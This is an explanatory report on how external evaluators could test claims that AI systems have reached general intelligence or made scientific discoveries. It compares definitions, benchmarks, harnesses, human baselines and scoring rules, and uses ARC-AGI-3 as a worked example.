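# How external evaluators would assess claims of artificial general intelligence and AI scientific discovery

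## What are the milestones, and what is an external assessment?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, though each organization that uses the term defines the threshold differently. Some of the companies that build AI systems (developers) now say that they have reached AGI or are close to it, and some say that their systems make new scientific discoveries. An external assessment is a check on either kind of claim by an external evaluator, someone outside the developer who tests the system or judges the evidence.

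A recent claim of general intelligence came with GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A recent claim of discovery came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the developer Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers.

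### A system or a result

The Riemann claim concerns a proof, which a mathematician can check while knowing nothing about Claude. Alpöge did not specify in his announcement which version of Claude he had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted. This omission does not affect the mathematics, but an evaluator who wanted to assess Claude would not know which version to test.

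A claim of general intelligence is about the system itself, across an endless range of tasks, so an evaluator can test only a sample. One clear failure at something most people can do counts against the claim much more than one success counts for it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from the developer Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one would fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. A claim to have proved a theorem, by contrast, needs only one correct proof, however many attempts failed before it.

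(Other discoveries can be much harder to check than a proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that a physicist on OpenAI's research staff produced with Astra. In late November it was still unverified and in dispute.)

People usually draw broader conclusions from such a result, though. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued that if AI could help with a problem this hard, the main constraints left would be specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation. News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he also predicted AI systems would soon conduct AI research on their own. He may be right, but the proof alone is not enough evidence for that conclusion. Evaluators would also want to know how many other problems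 Claude had failed to solve, how much of the direction came from Alpöge (who says he steered the research toward a promising approach), and whether skill in mathematics carries over to work that needs experiments.

It also matters which system produced a result. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an association that runs a conference and a journal in the field, points out that by OpenAI's own account a more capable internal model generated the solution. Astra formalised and verified it. So the solution, if it holds, is evidence about what OpenAI can build but only weak evidence about Astra.

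### Defining, measuring and deciding

Assessing a claim involves three jobs. Somebody has to define what would count as reaching the milestone, somebody has to measure what the system does or check whether the result holds, and somebody has to decide whether the measurement meets the definition. In a driving test, these jobs are separate. Officials set out what a competent driver must be able to do, an examiner marks the driving, and a licensing office grants or refuses the licence.

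Announcements about AI tend to skip the first job. Three days after Astra's launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a level of evidence. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, from a commentator's education newsletter, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's words as a historical claim, a guess about how people will one day describe this period. That reading seems fair, and it means an evaluator could test little of what Brockman said.

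People who agree on a system's test scores can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI exists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his working definition then was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building an Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a far more demanding standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came with the first large language models. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while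 a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does these jobs separately. ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation, and ARC-AGI-3 is its set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that a player must work out without instructions. The foundation first defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It then reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human solver on 96% of levels. Finally, it declines to call Astra AGI, because the environments are closed-ended and it had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. OpenAI's launch page quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His remark describes a measurement on this benchmark, though a hurried reader could take it for a verdict on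 AGI.

In mathematics the definition is usually the easy part, because the conjecture already exists in writing, but the other two jobs can still be done separately. Alpöge released his proof as some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every logical step follows. No human could read it all, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, so a computer checked each step. People still had to decide whether the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed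 the problem as open a week later. The two positions are compatible because the Lean groups assessed whether the proof is correct, while Clay's rules also require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

### Who can do each job

The candidates differ in what they can see, in who pays them and in whether anyone has to act on their answer.

| Who | Defining | Measuring | Deciding |
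|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can write its own definition | Has the fullest access to the system | Can announce a verdict, but in its own case |
| Paid contractor | Usually works to the client's definition | Runs tests with the access the client grants | Reports to the client, who may or may not publish |
| Independent institute | Can publish its own definition and tests | Needs the developer's cooperation, or a public version of the system | Can give or withhold a verdict that binds nobody |
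| Government body | Can put a definition into law | Tests by agreement, or under legal powers if it has them | Can attach legal consequences |
| Journal | Sets the standard for publication | Relies on referees, who read the work and seldom repeat it | Accepts or rejects a result, not a system |
| Prize committee | Writes the rules of the prize | Mostly relies on checks by others | Awards or withholds the prize |
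| Expert panel | Interprets a definition, often someone else's | Mostly reads evidence that others have gathered | Gives a judgement that a contract can make binding |

The developer appears in the first row because it can do all three jobs, and often does. Its work can still be useful. The framework by Burnell and colleagues comes from a company with an obvious interest in the answer, but outsiders can apply it, and it requires an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

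Self-reported measurements need more care. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five figures that had changed after publication. The reported rate of false statements, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The changes may have an innocent explanation, but an evaluator trying to confirm a figure has to know which one the developer stands by.

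A mathematical discovery is easier to assess externally than a claim of general intelligence, because outsiders can check the proof without access to the AI system. Andrew Sutherland, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, verified the Riemann proof on his own computer. He told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had also seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. None of these checks required Anthropic's permission. A test of general intelligence requires access to the system itself, which normally stays on the developer's machines.

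### The terms of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the driving test, it consists of the manoeuvres on the examiner's sheet and the rule for marking them. An evaluator can use a benchmark to compare two learners or two AI systems.

A learner driver who knows the test route beforehand and practises it every evening for a month may pass and still be unable to cope on other roads. Examiners can prevent this by keeping the route secret. In a *held-out test* of an AI system, the developer likewise sees neither the tasks nor the answers, so it cannot have trained the system on them. Burnell and colleagues want tests of this kind, and complain that many of the good benchmarks are fully public.

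A model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model during a test: its tools, memory, instructions and number of attempts. Similarly, a learner driver would find a driving test easier with parking sensors, satellite navigation or five tries at the same manoeuvre. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, the best score was 62.7%. In the other, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, the best score was 99.9%.

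ARC Prize treats Astra's scores as measures of different things. One is how models compare under identical minimal conditions, and the other is how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit the awkward consequence that adding a tool can make a system count as more intelligent, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator names the harness next to the score.

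A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI system. Without one, a score is hard to interpret, just as a driving test mark of 80 out of 100 means little unless we know how licensed drivers do on the same route in the same kind of car. The group must be stated because taxi drivers and newly licensed drivers would give very different baselines. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, used the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This leaves out people who failed the level, so the baseline is somewhat tougher than "the average person". Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI system.

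Even when all of this is in order, a test can have low *construct validity*, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving test held only in one town in good weather, for example, may not show whether a learner can drive safely on ice. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet during the test, the score reflects its searching rather than its memory.

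The last part is the pass mark. Once a licence depends on it, the pass mark resembles a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability that is supposed to have consequences when crossed. Driving examiners commonly forgive a few small faults but not a single dangerous one, so excellent parking cannot make up for running a red light. Whoever writes the definition of AGI decides whether its threshold should work this way or whether a high average is enough.

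The analogy fits discovery less well. A valid result proves that a discovery was made, but it does not show which parts of the work the AI did and which parts people did, or whether the AI can do other, more basic tasks.

### What depends on the verdict

Contract terms can depend on whether a system counts as AGI, as they have in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Some developers have also published safety policies that call for stronger protections once a system reaches a capability threshold, so a finding that a system falls just short is also a reason not to apply them. If a law covers only systems above some level of ability, someone needs the authority to decide which systems those are, and companies need to be able to tell in advance whether they must comply.

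Some companies already discuss AGI in their disclosures to investors. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* reports that The Motley Fool, an investment publisher, found 29 companies using AGI-related language in filings with the US securities regulator since January 2023. Of these, 21 had started after June 2025, and 14 described AGI as an opportunity while six described it as a risk. The number is still small, but these companies are telling investors about a milestone that has no agreed definition. Claims of discovery can also matter to investors. Eisenstadt and Metz report that Alpöge announced his proof just after Anthropic's record-breaking stock-market debut and called the timing "horrible". Nothing in his account suggests that he had shareholders in mind, but confirmation is more credible when it comes from someone who owns no shares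 in the company.

Scientific credit is at stake as well as the Clay Institute's million dollars. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement set off a dispute over who deserved the credit, which Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions in her account of the later proof, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Confirming that every step of a proof is correct cannot resolve such a dispute.

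## What would an evaluator have to measure to establish general intelligence?

To establish general intelligence, an evaluator needs a definition that says which tasks count, whom to compare the system with and what score is high enough. Researchers have proposed several, and they call for very different measurements. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped write three of them between 2007 and 2026. The first relies on a formula that no computer can evaluate, and the third on a plan to give people and machines the same tests.

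### A score over all possible tasks

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any task can be described this way with some imagination.

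Their formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent under test, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
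- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

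The formula does capture generality. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played at the highest level, would score very low because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

However, nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language (Legg and Hutter's "reference machine"), so changing the language can change which of two agents scores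 higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

They answer the first difficulty by arguing that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice they run a number of statistical tests. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. The definition should therefore stay fixed while the tests improve. The same objection applies to defining AGI as a high score on a particular benchmark.

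*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that a practical test would run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results. But a sample that followed the formula's weights would consist mostly of very simple puzzles, so the results would be weak evidence of whether a system could organise a conference. They also wouldn't show whether the system had reached human level. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and they suspect that the human brain, which is specialised for processing human sensory input, might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

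### Learning speed

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other ten million. They would get the same score on a test of chess skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much experience the system needed as well as how good it became.

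This is why the environments in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions and the foundation counts a player's actions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real-world tasks also demand. A system's earlier experience makes the results hard to interpret, because a player who has spent years on similar games will need fewer actions, and outsiders seldom know what a developer put into the training data. New environments reduce this problem, but they can't show how much the model has practiced on other games.

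### Breadth and level of performance

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, which Legg and colleagues published in 2023, distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, and an evaluator would have to measure both. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains that the framework compares systems with people skilled at the task. A system that matches the 50th percentile of these people across a wide range of non-physical tasks is a "competent AGI", one that matches the 90th percentile is an "expert AGI", and one that beats everybody is superintelligent. The tasks include metacognitive ones (thinking about one's own thinking), such as judging whether an answer is likely to be right.

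The percentiles are precise, but "a wide range" is vague. Todd points out that both scales are continuous and that any cut-off for generality is arbitrary. Two evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a system is general, because one had thirty kinds of task in mind and the other three hundred.

OpenAI's charter chooses the tasks by their economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by a list of mental abilities. It deliberately avoids an economic definition, arguing that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent.

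### Ten domains from human intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over decades by giving many people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

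The framework has ten broad domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 would mean AGI. The table shows how Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
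| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that Napoleon never fought in South Africa when a question assumes he did | 4 | 4 |
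| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These results are from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, although OpenAI had released several stronger ones by then. The 57% figure is therefore not an estimate of GPT-6 Astra's score.

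The zeros for memory storage are easy to miss in ordinary use because a chatbot that can hold a whole book in its current conversation seems to have an excellent memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround, in which a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere, a "capability contortion". An evaluator who asks about a shopping list in the conversation where the user dictated it is testing working memory. Storage is the ability to learn something on Monday and use it on Thursday, so testing it requires a separate, later session.

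Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't simply train on the answers, and the definition can outlive any particular benchmark. But different graders may arrive at different totals, as the paper acknowledges. This is a serious weakness for an external assessment unless the graders publish their questions and the marks they gave.

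### The DeepMind protocol

Burnell and colleagues agree that evaluators should start from human cognition, but they object that earlier efforts, including the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of it and lack robust comparisons with real people. They list ten faculties, eight of which are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want evaluators to measure it alongside the ten faculties.

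The protocol has three steps: test the system, test people on the same tasks, and compare the results. To assess memory, for example, an evaluator could test one of the framework's narrower abilities, remembering to do something when a cue arises, like buying milk when you pass the shop. The test could be a long office task in which the system has to send a certain file as soon as a certain name appears.

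A memory task should be targeted, meaning that failure on it should point to poor memory. If its instructions confuse many participants, it also tests reading comprehension. The task should also be held out and independently audited. Burnell and colleagues want a mix of easy and hard tasks, because systems sometimes fail at things that people find trivial, and a mix of formats, because the quirks of a format can raise or lower a score. For example, a system that does well only on multiple-choice questions may have learned patterns specific to that format.

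Then people take the test. Burnell and colleagues limit the sample to adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States) because real-world tasks use abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and improve through schooling.

In the last step, the evaluator calculates the percentage of these people the system outperformed. If it did better than 640 out of 1,000, it is at the 64th percentile for memory. Repeating this for the other nine faculties gives a *cognitive profile*, a set of separate scores comparing the system with people. The evaluator can score each faculty by combining the task results or by using a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

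Each percentile needs a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: poor or repetitive tasks, tasks that don't isolate the faculty being tested, and the randomness of AI systems, whose results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. The choice of people adds error too. With a random sample of 1,000, a result at the 64th percentile could easily be off by three points in either direction. That error is easy to calculate, and so is the variation between attempts if the evaluator can run enough of them. Whether a task isolates memory is much harder to quantify, and it could matter more than everything else.

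Burnell and colleagues describe what different profiles would mean but do not say which profile would count as AGI. A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate because it depends on who happened to be sampled.

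Many of the tests the protocol requires didn't exist when Burnell and colleagues published it in March 2026. Their employer, Google DeepMind, named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an entrant, zxsimon, describes winning the executive functions track with a teammate. The winning tests still have to go through the protocol's own checks before anybody can base a verdict on them.

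### Which humans?

A claim of "human-level" performance means little unless the evaluator specifies which humans the system is compared with. For example, a system that diagnoses illnesses from written case notes might do better than 97% of adults, because most have no medical training, but better than only 30% of doctors (these figures are invented). The same system would easily pass a comparison with the median adult but fail one with the median skilled person, which is the standard for a "competent AGI". It would fall far short of the best diagnosticians.

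Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. Today's models can do things that most people can't, such as winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad, and he finds it uninteresting that they beat randomly chosen humans. His choice seems right for judging whether AI could take over people's jobs. An ordinary adult is a better comparison for judging whether a machine has the general abilities of a person, because nobody denies that ordinary adults have general intelligence, even though they can't perform surgery.

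Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure a group of "well-educated adults", though the term sounds as if it falls somewhere between the two. They say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension tested, and that a college degree alone doesn't make somebody well educated in this sense. Many graduates would presumably fall short on musical judgement or mental rotation.

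Similarly, few people are above the median on all ten faculties in the DeepMind profile. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be about one in eleven. So a system could miss this standard and still be as general as most of the people it was compared with. An evaluator could find out how much this matters by profiling each person in the sample too and reporting how many would pass.

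A representative sample of 1,000 adults may not include any research mathematicians, so a score at its 99th percentile doesn't show whether a system can do research mathematics. To compare a system with experts, evaluators need a separate sample of experts.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter looked for an absolute scale of intelligence, because an IQ score only ranks a person within a group and they thought that machines might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. The later frameworks replaced it with one that an evaluator can use in practice.

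### From ten scores to one number

People want a single number because ten scores don't fit in a headline. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domains with equal weight, so the total equals the average of the domain scores when each is out of 100. Other methods can give very different results. A system that scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth has an average of 82, but it would score 10 if the overall score were its lowest domain score.

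- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82.
- The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives about 72.
- The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals. The nine strong domains contribute 9/90 = 0.1 and the weak one contributes 1/10 = 0.1, so the result is 10 / 0.2 = 50.
- The minimum is 10.

A second system that scored 82 in every domain would get 82 under all four rules. The two systems have the same arithmetic mean, but the other three rules score the second one higher, with a larger margin under stricter rules.

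Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a score of 90% on speed adds nine points to the total even if the system can't retain anything new, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a system could reach a total of 90% with a zero for memory storage and be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", so they recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the total.

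Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that takes this into account. All four rules above belong to one family, the generalised mean. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ,

AGI(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting it to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. At zero the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't pick one value. He calculates AGI(p) for the whole range from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve:

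AGI(AUC) = ½ ∫ AGI(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The system with nine scores of 90 and one of 10 would have an area under the curve (AUC) of about 70. Fourati also rescored the two models that Hendrycks and colleagues had tested. He starts from a score of 58% for GPT-5, but their paper now gives 57%.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
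| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range (AUC) | 7 | 24 |

On this measure, GPT-5's AGI score in 2025 was 24% instead of more than 50%. Fourati thinks even 24% is generous because the domain scores are themselves averages. For example, GPT-5 earned its six points for auditory processing by recognising speech and for its own voice, but got none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar sounds apart.

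The exact figure of 24 deserves caution, though, because it depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. With a hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 instead of 16, and its overall score about 36 instead of 24. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth. Fourati also argues that his scores are closer than the arithmetic mean to the models' results on difficult reasoning benchmarks, such as the 18% that a version of GPT-5 achieved on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC test. But percentages on two tests can be close by coincidence. Stronger evidence would be that, across many models, the new score predicts performance on other tasks better than the arithmetic mean does.

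A strict rule for combining ability scores, such as taking their minimum or harmonic mean, makes some sense because abilities depend on one another. Someone who forgets everything overnight can't run a six-month project, however well they reason during the day. But some weaknesses matter much less than others. A deaf mathematician might score close to zero on auditory processing, and a strict rule would then put her general intelligence close to zero as well, which is absurd. The psychologist David Wechsler designed his intelligence tests partly because existing ones relied so heavily on language that they put deaf people at a disadvantage. Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

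The best rule is probably to set a minimum standard for abilities that nearly everything else depends on, such as learning and memory, and to average the scores for the rest. Deciding which abilities need a minimum requires a judgement about what general intelligence is. People can reasonably disagree about that, and no calculation can settle it.

Forecasts depend on the same judgement. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the arithmetic score to suggest that AI was already halfway to AGI. Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, gives a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system could reach 95 with full marks in nine domains and only half marks in memory storage, so his forecast could come true without settling whether such a system is AGI.

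### Do human abilities fit machines?

The most important objection to both ten-part frameworks is that they rest on a theory of human abilities. The domains in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory come from patterns in human test scores, and nobody has shown that the same patterns hold for AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a standardised human test has a fixed procedure that different examiners can repeat, but that this doesn't guarantee construct validity when the test-taker is a machine. It also doesn't guarantee *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score stands for the same ability in people and machines.

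Some tasks that help measure intelligence in people don't measure it in machines. When people repeat a long string of digits backwards, they use the same working memory that they use to follow a complicated argument, so their scores help predict how well they can follow one. A simple program can reverse a million digits without being able to follow any argument. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that some of the memory and arithmetic tasks in intelligence tests had become trivial for computers and were no longer meaningful measures of a machine's intelligence.

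Psychologists can often test a few abilities and infer the others, because human abilities tend to rise and fall together. The GPT-5 profile suggests that this pattern doesn't carry over to AI systems. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, got full marks in mathematics and a zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be a rare neurological case in a person. An evaluator of AI systems therefore has to test each ability directly.

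Burnell and colleagues concede much of the objection. They think that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. They call their list a starting point that others should revise. Their main defence is that the framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it. For instance, they require a system to keep track of information over time, but they don't require a human-like split between short-term and long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to model a test on.

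A test is easier to justify when the task matters in its own right. If a system can't remember on Thursday what its user said on Monday, it lacks something that nearly every adult has, and no theory of human abilities is needed to see that. A test is much harder to justify when it stands in for something else, such as a card-sorting puzzle used to predict whether the system would adapt to a change of plan at work. The puzzle may predict this in people but not in machines.

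Evaluators can check whether AI systems that do well on the puzzle also do well on real work by giving a few dozen systems both the puzzle and a range of real tasks in which the plans change halfway through. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of research is still needed for all ten faculties. Until somebody does it, a low score on a stand-in test is a reason to look for failures in real tasks, and a high score is weak evidence that there won't be any.

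## What makes a test of an AI system trustworthy?

Even a well-chosen task can produce a misleading score if the system has practised on near-copies of it, the harness erases the system's memory between moves, or the answer key is wrong. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test to examine from start to finish because ARC Prize has published its scoring formula, much of its human data and a table of GPT-6 Astra's results under different conditions.

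### The tasks and who keeps them

In an ARC-AGI-3 environment, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects fall and bump into each other.

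The first level of each environment is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make sure nobody could win by luck, ARC Prize had a program press keys at random. ARC Prize rejected any level, other than the introductory ones, that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

ARC Prize lets anyone play 25 of its 135 environments. It reserves 55 for a competition and uses the other 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks there. It requires developers to agree not to retain the tasks, but acknowledges that some could leak over time.

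### What the score means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. To establish this, it paid members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco, with a $5 bonus for each environment they solved. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the data, reports 458. Each person saw an environment only once. About ten people tried each environment, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two completed every level.

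The 100% figure means that at least one person has solved each environment, not that a typical person can solve them all. In the public set, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the environment r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions that a system needs, a, with the human median, h. If a is at least h, the system gets

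level score = (h / a)²

If the median is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more, and the final score is the average over all environments. Beating the median earns a small bonus, which can make up for being slower on another level in the same environment.

A score of 100% requires a system to complete every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it. Most people would score well below that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public environments. Astra's lower score of 62.7% might therefore be better than the average tester's, although Astra played the semi-private set, which differs in difficulty.

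ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median because one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that skill alone couldn't match. The switch and the bonus together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but evaluators need to know about the switch when they compare older and newer results.

### Whether the system has seen the tasks

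*Contamination* means that material from a test has entered a system's training data. Keeping the tasks private prevents a system from memorising the answers, but according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a developer can still have a model generate millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. The private puzzles are then new to the system only in their details.

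ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt gave the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", matching the colour code in ARC puzzles. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the score.

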